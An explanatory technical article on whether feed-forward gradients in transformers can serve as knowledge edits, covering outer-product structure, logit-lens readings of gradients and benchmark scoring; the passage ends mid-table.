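# Can gradients in transformer feed-forward layers serve as edits for inserting facts?

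## Feed-forward layers, gradients and what it means to edit a fact

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answer about one particular fact by altering some of its weights (the numbers set by training), without retraining the model. For example, an editor might try to make a model that completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona" answer "Paris" instead, while leaving everything else it can do unchanged. Several of the best-known methods alter only the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The most obvious candidate for the alteration is the gradient, which every training run already computes. It measures how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of a chosen answer.

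### One prompt through a transformer

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) ran the Messi prompt through GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. This prompt has six tokens: "L", "ion", "el", "Messi", "plays" and "for". An embedding matrix turns each token into a column vector of 1,024 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

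Each of the 24 blocks makes two additions to the stream. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the position of "for" can pick up what the model has computed about "Messi". The feed-forward layer then works on each position's vector separately, in two matrix multiplications with a nonlinearity between them:

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad v = W_{\text{out}}\,k, \qquad h \leftarrow h + v$$

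Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, and $x$ is the layer's input, which is $h$ after a rescaling step. Most derivations leave out this step and the constant bias terms. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, and GPT-2 uses a smoother version. The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ widens the vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, and the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ brings it back to 1,024. The fourfold widening is typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

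After the last block, the unembedding $U$ turns the residual stream into scores. It has one vector $u_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and the score of a token is the dot product of its vector with the stream at the final position. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_j = u_j^\top h, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The scores are dot products, so anything a layer adds to the stream along the direction $u_{\text{Paris}}$ raises the score of "Paris". GPT-2 Medium gives "Barcelona" the highest probability.

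Newer models often have a third matrix in the feed-forward layer. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, write the layer of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as $W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{in}}x)\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. These models compute $k$ differently, but the last step is still $v = W_{\text{out}}k$, so an argument that rests only on that step applies to them too.

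### Why people looked for facts in these layers

The same computation, spelled out term by term, looks like a lookup. Let $r_i^\top$ be the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $c_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$v = \sum_i \sigma(r_i^\top x)\, c_i$$

The row $r_i$ measures how well the incoming vector matches some pattern, which sets how much of the column $c_i$ the layer adds to the stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested this resemblance to a key-value memory, calling the rows keys and the columns values. They sampled ten rows per layer from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and for each row they retrieved the 25 sentence openings from the training data that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns the openings shared.

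They found at least one pattern for every row, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text that ends in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more often topics. For example, one row in the top layer responded to passages about television shows, whatever the wording.

The evidence for the column half of the lookup was weaker. If a column stored the continuation of its row's pattern, its highest-scoring token should match the word that followed in the row's strongest example. That almost never happened in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upward the match rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but nearly all columns still failed to match. The entries also act in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token differed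 from the top token of every column in it.

Two years later, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) made the looser and better-supported claim that a column tends to promote a concept rather than one specific next word. One column in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" together. Annotators could match 37% of the top tokens of sampled GPT-2 columns to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. More persuasively, Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's generated text by almost half by turning up just ten columns, so the columns affect the output as well as being interpretable.

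If some layer holds an entry that responds to text about Messi and returns a vector favouring "Barcelona", then one could correct the fact by rewriting that entry. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) pursued this idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, motivated by causal tracing experiments that pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. However, they took the unit of storage to be the whole matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ rather than one row and one column. They treated this matrix as an associative memory, a linear map that returns a stored vector for each vector it receives.

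From here on, key and value have the meanings Meng and colleagues give them. A key is the whole activation $k$ that enters $W_{\text{out}}$ at a given token position, and a value is the vector $v = W_{\text{out}}k$ that the matrix returns for it. This definition also fits better with a later finding by Avrahamy and colleagues that most single entries mix several unrelated concepts. That finding is a reason not to look for a fact in one row and one column, but it doesn't settle whether a fact corresponds to one whole key.

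### Reading an internal vector as tokens

Much of the evidence about gradients depends on a trick for making internal vectors legible. The final residual vector becomes a list of token probabilities when the unembedding multiplies it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same operation to vectors from the middle of the network, and called it the logit lens (logits are the token scores before the softmax):

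$$\text{lens}(x) = \text{softmax}(U x)$$

with the model's last rescaling step applied to $x$ first. In the largest GPT-2 the early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, and the guesses then improved layer by layer, often coming close to the final answer well before the end. One plausible reason is that every layer adds to the same stream, which makes it easy for all layers to share one set of directions.

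On the Messi prompt, Katz and colleagues applied the lens to the vectors entering the feed-forward layer at layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium. At "plays", the top tokens were "football", "golf" and "alongside". At "for", they were "Team", "team" and "a", so a little past halfway through the model the stream already pointed to a team, but not yet to Barcelona. At "Messi", they were "Jr", "Junior" and "Sr", which can follow a surname but have nothing to do with football.

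As that last reading shows, the method is limited because a vector can hold information that doesn't correspond directly to a next token. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the lens shows only part of what the vector contains. It is also least reliable in the early layers. The lens can also be applied to gradients, because the unembedding works on any vector of the right length.

### Loss, gradient and gradient step

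Suppose now that the model should answer "Paris". This is the target token, $t$. The cross-entropy loss measures how far the model is from giving it:

$$L = -\log p_t$$

If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The loss falls to about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and to zero at a probability of 1.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix $W$ is a matrix of the same shape, whose entries are the slopes of the loss along each weight:

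$$(\nabla_W L)_{ij} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

For one feed-forward output matrix in GPT-2 Medium that means about 4.2 million slopes. A positive slope means that increasing the weight would increase the loss, so to lower the loss one moves every weight against its slope. That is a gradient step, with a step size $\eta$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W L$$

For a small enough $\eta$, the loss falls by about $\eta\,\lVert\nabla_W L\rVert^2$, the step size times the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. This approximation fails for large steps, but changing the model's answer in a single step often requires a large one.

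Backpropagation is the procedure that computes all these slopes in one pass. It starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the token scores and works back towards the input by the chain rule. Where the forward pass computed $y = Wa$, the backward pass computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = W^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

The vector $\partial L/\partial y$, the upstream gradient, gives the direction in which the matrix's output would have to move to change the loss. The gradient for $W$ is the product of this vector and the activation $a$.

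In ordinary training, each gradient step averages over many texts and is one of many steps. Editing by gradient uses the same formulas on a single prompt and often changes only one matrix, so it lacks any protection that comes from averaging over varied text.

### Facts, edits and how researchers score them

Most of the editing literature represents a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (Paris, is located in, France). A prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. An edit is a weight change $W \rightarrow W + \Delta W$ meant to replace the object of one such triple, turning (Lionel Messi, plays for, Barcelona) into (Lionel Messi, plays for, Paris). Many prompts can express the same subject and relation, so an edit that changes the answer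 to only one of them has changed the model's response to that wording rather than the fact.

Most published results use two test sets, zsRE and CounterFact. The older, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), is a question-answering set from 2017 that later researchers adapted for editing. Each record has a fact to insert, a rephrased version of the question, and an unrelated fact picked at random from the same set. Unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the supposedly new answer on zsRE 22.2% of the time. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to provide harder cases. Its facts to insert are false, and their objects start out with low scores compared with the true ones. It has 21,919 records, each with one prompt to edit, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects.

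*Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reproduces a CounterFact record about the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edit changes her mother tongue from French to English, and each of the three standard measures has its own prompt:

| Measure | Example prompt | Wanted answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
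| Generalisation | Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of | English |
| Specificity | Michel Rocard is a native speaker of | French |

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generalisation is how often it does so for paraphrases of that prompt. "Paraphrase" is used loosely here, since a prompt about a person's mother tongue may be reworded to ask about the language of the place she comes from, and the two can differ. Specificity is how far answers about other, similar subjects stay the same.

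How much damage an edit appears to do depends heavily on which other facts are tested. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* proposes testing neighbours like the Louvre, which share the tower's original city. These subjects lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, so damage is most likely to appear there. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, which amounts to repeated gradient steps, accuracy on the random, unrelated facts in zsRE fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the score on CounterFact's neighbours fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. A good specificity score on zsRE is therefore weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

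Scoring rules also differ, and this is the main way to go wrong when comparing papers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) describes the two usual rules. For zsRE, the new answer must be the model's top-ranked token, while for CounterFact it only has to be more likely than the old answer. If an edited model gives "the" a probability of 0.20, the new answer "Paris" 0.03 and the old answer "Barcelona" 0.02 after the Messi prompt, the edit succeeds under the CounterFact rule but fails under the zsRE rule.

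Different scoring rules can produce very different numbers for nominally the same experiment. Meng and colleagues tested their editing method, ROME, on GPT-2 XL and scored it by comparing the two answers. It reached 96.4% on CounterFact paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours. Katz and colleagues ran ROME on the same model and test set but required the correct answer to be the top-ranked token, and got 71.9% and 10.9%. Their sample was smaller (1,000 records against 7,500), but that cannot account for a gap of this size.

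The neighbour figure is very low, but the unedited model scored only 11.2% by the same rule. GPT-2 usually continues CounterFact prompts with a word like "a" or "the", so it had few correct top-ranked answers to lose. Specificity figures therefore mean little without the unedited model's score, and efficacy and generalisation results under one rule do not carry over to the other.

The loss $-\log p_t$ covers only one prompt and one token. A small step against its gradient is guaranteed to make "Paris" more likely after "Lionel Messi plays for". But the loss has no term for other ways of asking about Messi's club, or for his former teammates, whose answers should stay the same. The step's effect on those prompts depends on how the model's keys and values are arranged, so we can't tell from the loss alone whether its gradient is already the edit we want.

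## The shape of a feed-forward gradient

The gradient for one feed-forward output matrix of GPT-2 Medium has about 4.2 million entries, but on the six-token Messi prompt, six pairs of vectors determine all of them. Each pair consists of the matrix's input at one token and the upstream gradient at that token. Researchers can use these pairs to work out what a gradient step writes into the weights, and can check much of the answer by reading the vectors as tokens.

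### One outer product per token

Take a matrix that computes $y = Wa$ at a single token position, and write $\delta$ for the upstream gradient $\partial L/\partial y$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only through the output $y_i$, and raising it by a small amount raises $y_i$ by $a_j$ times that amount. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,a_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta\,a^\top$$

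A column times a row is an outer product, and it fills a whole matrix. For example,

$$\delta = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad a = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\\1\end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta a^\top = \begin{pmatrix}6&0&2\\-3&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row is a multiple of $a^\top$ and every column is a multiple of $\delta$. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns, so this matrix has rank one. The middle column is zero because the middle input was zero, and a gradient step doesn't change a weight whose input was zero.

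A prompt has several tokens, and the model uses the same $W$ at each of them. Each position contributes its own outer product, and the gradient is their sum:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\,a_i^\top$$

Here $\delta_i$ and $a_i$ are whole vectors, one pair for each of the $n$ tokens. A sum of $n$ rank-one matrices has rank at most $n$. *Bi-Phase Training* (Gurung and Campbell, 2026) derives the same bound for a batch of training examples, with the number of examples in place of the number of tokens. For the Messi prompt, the six pairs contain 30,720 numbers, less than 1% of the number of weights in the matrix.

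For an edit, the gradient in the last layer has rank one. The loss depends only on the model's prediction after the final token, "for". In an earlier layer, the vector at "Messi" can still influence that prediction, because attention in a later block may carry information from "Messi" to "for". In the last block, attention runs before the feed-forward layer, so nothing the layer adds at "Messi" can reach "for". The upstream gradients at the first five tokens are therefore zero, and only the final token contributes to the gradient. This exception disappears in ordinary training, where the loss includes a prediction at every position.

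Katz and colleagues checked these predictions on 100 randomly chosen CounterFact prompts, each paired with its new answer from the dataset. They used GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and ran one backward pass per prompt with plain gradient descent. The gradient of the input matrix had rank one in the last layer. In the other layers, its rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time. In the exceptions, the rank was one or two lower, which means that the vectors at some tokens were linearly dependent.

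Rank counts every direction, however small, so it makes these gradients look more varied than they are. Most of the upstream gradients had a length close to zero. Katz and colleagues could match individual rows and columns of the gradient matrices to just one or two of the prompt's vectors.

### Imprint and shift

The feed-forward layer has two matrices, which face the residual stream from opposite sides. The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ takes in a vector $x$ from the stream, and the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ takes in the key $k$ and returns a vector to the stream. With $\gamma_i$ for the upstream gradient of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $\delta_i$ for that of $W_{\text{out}}$, the two gradients are

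$$\nabla_{W_{\text{in}}} L = \sum_i \gamma_i\,x_i^\top, \qquad \nabla_{W_{\text{out}}} L = \sum_i \delta_i\,k_i^\top$$

In GPT-2 Medium, $x_i$ and $\delta_i$ have 1,024 entries, and $\gamma_i$ and $k_i$ have 4,096. The logit lens takes vectors with 1,024 entries, so it can be applied to one factor of each gradient. That factor is the forward-pass input $x_i$ for $W_{\text{in}}$ and the upstream gradient $\delta_i$ for $W_{\text{out}}$.

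To see what a gradient step does, take a single token position, update one matrix, and run that matrix again on the same input:

$$(W_{\text{in}} - \eta\,\gamma x^\top)\,x = W_{\text{in}}x - \eta\,\lVert x\rVert^2\,\gamma$$

$$(W_{\text{out}} - \eta\,\delta k^\top)\,k = W_{\text{out}}k - \eta\,\lVert k\rVert^2\,\delta$$

In the input matrix, row $j$ changes by $-\eta\,\gamma_j x^\top$. The step adds a scaled copy of the input $x$ to the row if $\gamma_j$ is negative and subtracts one if it is positive. A row that has gained a copy of $x$ responds more strongly when $x$ recurs, so the layer adds more of the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint.

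The shift occurs in the output matrix, where column $j$ changes by $-\eta\,k_j\,\delta$. All the columns move along the same line, each in proportion to its activation on this prompt, so the layer's output moves in the direction $-\delta$.

Activations can also be negative, since GPT-2's nonlinearity lets $k_j$ fall slightly below zero. The step then adds $\delta$ to that column instead of subtracting it. When the layer runs, it multiplies the column by the same negative $k_j$, so the step's contribution to the output is scaled by $k_j^2$ and still points along $-\delta$.

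The proof covers one position at a time. With several tokens, the output at position $p$ changes by

$$-\eta\sum_i (k_i^\top k_p)\,\delta_i$$

so the upstream gradients from other tokens mix in, according to how similar their keys are to the key at $p$. The formula also holds for a key from an entirely different prompt, if one changes only this matrix. Updating both matrices together complicates matters further, because the imprint changes the keys that the shift relies on.

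### Why the target token comes last in the ranking

The name "shift" suggests movement towards the new answer, and whether that is right depends on the direction of $\delta$. At the very end of the network, leaving out the final rescaling step, the derivative of the loss with respect to the residual vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = U^\top(p - e_t) = -(1-p_t)\,u_t + \sum_{j\neq t} p_j\,u_j$$

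where $p$ is the vector of token probabilities and $e_t$ has a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere. The difference $p - e_t$ is the error vector. Its entries vary in size with the probability the model already gives the target, but their signs are always the same. The target's unembedding vector comes in with a minus sign and every other token's with a plus sign.

A gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, which here is away from "Paris". The logit lens, applied to this gradient, should therefore rank "Paris" near the bottom of the 50,257 tokens. The gradient step subtracts $\delta$, and $U(-\delta) = -U\delta$, so what the step adds to the stream has the reverse ranking. The step writes the tokens that the lens ranks as least probable and removes those it ranks as most probable.

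This reversal applies only to $W_{\text{out}}$. The vectors that the gradient writes into $W_{\text{in}}$ come from the forward pass. The gradient step adds them to some rows and subtracts them from others, so we read their most probable tokens in the usual way.

The formula describes the gradient at the top of the network, but this gradient also reaches lower layers at the final position. The last residual vector is the sum of the vector at any earlier layer and everything that later layers add. Backpropagation therefore passes $\partial L/\partial h$ directly to each layer, along with terms that go through the attention and feed-forward layers in between. Earlier positions have no such direct route, so any signal about "Paris" that reaches the position of "Messi" must pass back through attention, which can transform it.

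### From Barcelona to Paris

Katz and colleagues worked through the Messi edit in detail at layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium. The table sets the input vectors at each token beside the upstream gradients of the output matrix:

| Token | Most probable tokens for $x_i$ (imprinted in $W_{\text{in}}$) | Least probable tokens for $\delta_i$ (written to $W_{\text{out}}$) | Length of $\delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
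| L | a comma, "the" | "Paris", "ienne" | 0.029 |
| ion | "fall", "fish", "wood" | "France", "ée", "É" | 0.035 |
| el | "Cruz", "McC", "Esp" | "Libyan", "Libya", "France" | 0.067 |
| Messi | "Jr", "Junior", "Sr" | "vu", "igmat", "tain" | 0.165 |
| plays | "football", "golf", "alongside" | "Paris", "hotels", "Merit" | 0.026 |
| for | "Team", "team", "a" | "Paris", "Copenhagen" | 0.165 |

The row for "for" fits the theory very well. The step imprints a vector that the lens decodes as "team", and it moves the layer's output towards "Paris". If this were the whole gradient, one could describe it as a new rule to answer "Paris" where the context calls for a team. That rule isn't specific to Messi, although the full vector $x$ may well contain information about him that the lens doesn't show.

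At "Messi" the upstream gradient is just as large, but its least probable tokens are meaningless fragments. Katz and colleagues suggest that changes at the subject may alter the information that attention later carries away from it, in which case they wouldn't have to resemble any next token. This is reasonable but only a hypothesis, so the explanation based on "Paris" covers just one of the two places where the gradient is large.

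They also ran the lens on individual columns of the update. The column with the largest change, of length 1.212, had "Paris" and "Marse" (presumably the start of "Marseille") among the tokens it gained. Columns with mid-sized changes, of about 0.033, had "Paris" at the opposite end of the ranking because their activations were negative. For the smallest changes, of about 0.001, the lens gave nearly the same tokens as for a vector of zeros: a comma, "the" and "and". The step therefore changes a few columns a lot and many of the others very little.

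Other edits also show the old answer being removed. For the same Messi edit in Llama2-7B, the most probable tokens at "for" in the upper layers included "Barcelona" and "Argentina", the model's two most likely answers before the edit. For an edit in GPT-2 XL that changed the completion of "Pikachu is a type of" to "music", "Pokemon" was at one end of the ranking in the top layers and "music" was at the other. Around the middle of the network, "mammals" replaced "Pokemon" at its end of the ranking.

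However, these examples are favourable because the models already had a sensible answer. On about 84% of the CounterFact prompts, GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B did not rank the true answer first, and mostly continued with a word like "a" or "the". In those cases, the step pushes down a function word the hardest, rather than an old fact.

### Which tokens and layers the gradient changes most

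Katz and colleagues measured the length of the upstream gradients in every layer of GPT-2 XL, averaging over the parts of each prompt. The length was large at the subject's tokens in the early layers, up to around the first quarter of the network, and at the last token of the prompt, from about the second quarter to the middle. Nearly everywhere else, it was close to zero. The lengths of the matrix inputs followed no such pattern, so the concentration comes from the upstream gradients.

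A large upstream gradient means the loss is sensitive to the layer's output at that point. This doesn't show that the model stores the fact there, because a layer could be a good place to change the answer even if it played no part in producing the original one.

At the last token, the target ranked among the least probable tokens in most layers of GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7B. In GPT-2 XL, the other prompt tokens usually showed the same pattern, though less consistently. The pattern weakened in the first few layers. It also vanished in the final layer for every token except the last, because their upstream gradients are zero there.

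### Where the token reading becomes unreliable

The lens itself causes part of the trouble in the first few layers. *U-Space* (2026) points out that applying the unembedding to an intermediate vector amounts to assuming that the later layers change nothing. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier work found the lens unreliable in early layers, biased towards certain tokens, and useless on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

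For gradients, one can say exactly what goes wrong. Let $J_\ell$ be the Jacobian at layer $\ell$, the matrix of derivatives of the final residual vector with respect to the vector at that layer, both at the last token. Then, again leaving out the final rescaling step, the upstream gradient of the output matrix at that token is

$$\delta_\ell = J_\ell^\top\,U^\top(p - e_t)$$

The target's contribution is a multiple of $J_\ell^\top u_t$, whereas the logit lens compares a vector with $u_t$ itself. Near the top of the network, $J_\ell$ may be close to the identity, so the two vectors point in similar directions. With forty layers remaining, they can be very different. An upstream gradient in layer 3 could therefore be effective at raising the probability of "Paris" without resembling the unembedding vector for "Paris".

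*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which deals with this by averaging the Jacobian over many prompts and positions. It gives each token a vector at each layer, which measures how strongly an activation there promotes the token in the output. But *U-Space* reports that the lens works best after the first third of the network, so it would probably not make the earliest gradients easy to read either.

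Some of the vectors are unreadable only because they are short. The lens produces similar output for a tiny vector and a zero vector, whatever the tiny vector's direction. When Katz and colleagues rescaled the upstream gradients to a common length before applying the lens, tokens related to "Paris" showed up in more places.

Llama2-7B doesn't always rank the target last, so the strict version of the claim is false. On the Messi prompt, "Paris" was the second least probable token, just above an empty token. When the edit changed the completion of "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC", "BBC" was third from last at the final position. These are small departures in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

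The derivation also leaves out layer norms, bias terms and dropout. The rank bound still holds, because it applies to whatever vector enters the matrix. The token interpretation is less secure, because a layer norm discards the length of its input and so removes part of the gradient in the backward pass. The formula for $\partial L/\partial h$ is therefore only approximate in a real model.

The optimiser also affects the rank of the update. Adam, a very common optimiser for transformers, divides each entry of the update by an estimate of that entry's usual size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. The signs of a single outer product form another outer product, but the signs of a sum of six outer products generally don't, so the update can have a much higher rank than the gradient.

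Gurung and Campbell saw this in a three-layer network trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. After one Adam step, the change to the second layer had high rank across the batch sizes they tried, while the rank of the change from plain gradient descent stayed within the bound. The upstream gradients are the same under both optimisers, but an edit made with Adam is not a raw gradient edit, and imprint and shift describe it less well.

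The analysis also leaves out attention layers, which have their own matrices and gradients. Katz and Wolf later studied the backward pass of these layers in *Reversed Attention* (2024).

### Matrices that read and matrices that write

In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) start from the same outer products but reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with the shift. They sort a transformer's matrices by whether they read from the residual stream or write to it. For a matrix that reads, the activation $a$ lies in the stream, and for one that writes, the upstream gradient $\delta$ does. They then ask which directions in the stream a weight change favours.

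Their measure is the relative subspace fraction (RSF). Let $M$ be a weight change, and let $\Pi$ be the projection onto some chosen set of $k$ directions in a stream with $d$ dimensions. First compute the share of the weight change that lies in those directions:

$$f = \frac{\lVert \Pi M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}\ \text{ for writes}, \qquad f = \frac{\lVert M\Pi\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}\ \text{ for reads}$$

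where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Then divide by the share that a randomly oriented change would have:

$$\text{RSF} = \frac{f}{k/d}$$

An RSF of 1 means that the change does not favor the chosen directions. Ruscio and Thompson use $k = 50$, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, an RSF of 2 means that only 2.4% of the change lies in those directions.

The two main sets of directions they choose are the input directions, along which the activations entering a layer vary most, and the prediction directions, which the unembedding amplifies most. A change along the prediction directions therefore has the largest overall effect on the token scores.

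They applied this to 14 comparisons between a pretrained model and a version that developers had further trained to follow instructions or match human preferences. The seven pretrained models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families.

| Matrices | RSF, input directions | RSF, prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query and key (read) | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Attention value and feed-forward input (read) | 1.36 | 1.06 |
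| Attention output and feed-forward output (write) | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The main contrast is between 2.08 for reads in the input directions and 1.10 for writes in the prediction directions, but the 2.08 is for the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the model attends to. The feed-forward input matrix is in the group with 1.36, a much weaker preference. All these figures describe the total weight change after a whole stage of training, not a raw gradient.

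To study raw gradients, Ruscio and Thompson trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, a little further on three objectives. The gradients of the query and key matrices had an RSF of 7.6 to 10.0 in the input directions. Adam's steps had an RSF of only 3.1 to 5.9, so the optimiser removed roughly half of the preference. When they shuffled the pairing of upstream gradients with activations, the gradients' RSF barely changed. The orientation must therefore come from the activations, as one would expect if the gradient consists of copies of the inputs.

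This result agrees with the imprint but suggests a problem for editing. At the inputs to attention in Pythia-410M, the top 50 of 1,024 directions carried 44% of the activations' squared length on average. If feed-forward inputs are similarly lopsided, much of the vector that an edit imprints for Messi is common to text on many subjects, and the imprinted rows would respond to some of that text too.

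### Do write gradients point towards predictions?

The two papers appear to disagree about the write side. If gradient steps move the output matrix towards the target's unembedding vector, one might expect them to favour the prediction directions, but an RSF of 1.10 is hardly a preference.

Ruscio and Thompson looked for the cause in the upstream gradients at the outputs of the writing matrices. In the further training of Pythia-410M, these gradients were far from random, with 50 directions accounting for 57% to 74% of their variance. But those directions had little overlap with the prediction directions, about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.049 for random sets.

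Earlier in the model's training the picture was different. Over the pretraining of Pythia-410M, the overlap developed like this:

| Pretraining step | Overlap of upstream gradients with prediction directions |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.053 |
| 256 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.242 |
| 8,000 | 0.158 |
| 32,000 | 0.147 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.105 |

The writing matrices' RSF in the prediction directions followed a similar course, rising from 1.00 to a peak of 2.52 at step 1,000 and then falling to 1.30. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that write gradients point into the prediction directions only early in pretraining. "Mainly" would be more accurate than "only", since the gradients' overlap with those directions was still about twice the chance level at the end.

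*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It proves that early in training, the output matrix of an attention-only transformer mostly reflects how often each token directly follows each other token. An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, so its errors add up to a broad signal about which words are common and what tends to follow them. Once the model has learned those frequencies, its remaining errors are presumably more particular to each text. This would fit an early peak, but the theory doesn't cover feed-forward layers, so the connection is a guess.

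None of this contradicts the shift towards one token, because that token's vector need not lie in the top 50 directions of the unembedding, which are the ones that matter most across all tokens. Ruscio and Thompson measured something close to this when they averaged the unembedding vectors of a set of capitals, continents and chemical elements. In Pythia-410M, only about 48% of the average's squared length lay in the prediction directions. Averaging keeps what the vectors have in common, so a single token's vector probably has an even larger part outside those directions.

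The logit-lens evidence is also weaker than it looks. A last-place ranking shows that "Paris" is the best single-token label for what the step writes, but the label may cover only a small part of the step. Suppose that all token vectors had the same length and pointed in random directions in 1,024 dimensions. The largest cosine between a given vector and any of 50,257 tokens would then be around 0.13. An upstream gradient with a cosine of -0.15 to the vector for "Paris" would rank "Paris" last, even though only about 2% of the gradient's squared length lay along that vector. Real token vectors aren't random, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

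The two papers also use different losses. The gradients in Pythia-410M come from longer texts with predictions at many positions, and the model already assigns high probability to many of the right tokens. An edit uses a single prediction, and the model usually assigns low probability to the target token, so the target's vector dominates the error.

A further experiment confirms that directions outside the top 50 can affect particular tokens. Ruscio and Thompson took their average vector for capitals, continents and elements, and halved the component along that direction in the attention and feed-forward output matrices of every layer. This cut the probability of the chosen tokens by a factor of 20 to 30 in the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, but had almost no effect on one further-trained version of OLMo-2-7B and two of Mistral-7B.

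In Pythia-410M, they removed the parts inside and outside the prediction directions separately. The inside part suppressed the tokens more, by a factor of at least 20, but it doubled or tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The outside part reduced their probability about fourfold, with no measurable effect on perplexity. An edit should leave other answers unchanged, so a gradient that largely avoids the prediction directions may work better than one that lies along them. However, this evidence comes from 60 prompts in one small model and concerns suppressing tokens rather than inserting them.

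## How the probability of the target token shapes the gradient

When an edit trains GPT-2 Medium to answer "Paris", the gradient depends on the probability the model already gives that token, which may be 0.2 on one prompt and 0.00001 on another. The gradient also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens.

### Size and direction

In the error vector $p - e_t$, the entries of the competing tokens add up to $1-p_t$, which is also the size of the target's entry. Taking this factor out of the gradient at the top of the network gives

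$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (1-p_t)\,(\bar u - u_t), \qquad \bar u = \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\,u_j$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average of the competitors' unembedding vectors, weighted by probability. A gradient step moves the stream away from this average and towards the target's vector.

The factor $1-p_t$ scales the gradient. It is 0.1 when the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, and 0.999 when it gives it 0.001. The direction depends partly on the competing tokens, so the same target can produce different edits. The step for "Paris" moves the residual stream along $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Barcelona}}$ if "Barcelona" has nearly all the remaining probability, but along $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{the}}$ if "the" has it.

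Any component that all token vectors share cancels in the difference $\bar u - u_t$, because the weights in the average sum to one. This component does not affect the probabilities, since it adds the same amount to every token's score.

### Does the target's vector dominate?

Katz and colleagues say that the target's vector dominates this gradient. Its coefficient is the largest, since no single competitor's can exceed $1-p_t$, but one competitor's can come very close to that.

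For a rough measure, suppose that all token vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. Write $q_j = p_j/(1-p_t)$ for each competitor's share of the remaining probability. The part of the gradient's squared length that lies along the target's vector is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq t} q_j^2}$$

| How the competitors share the remaining probability | Part along the target's vector |
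|---|---|
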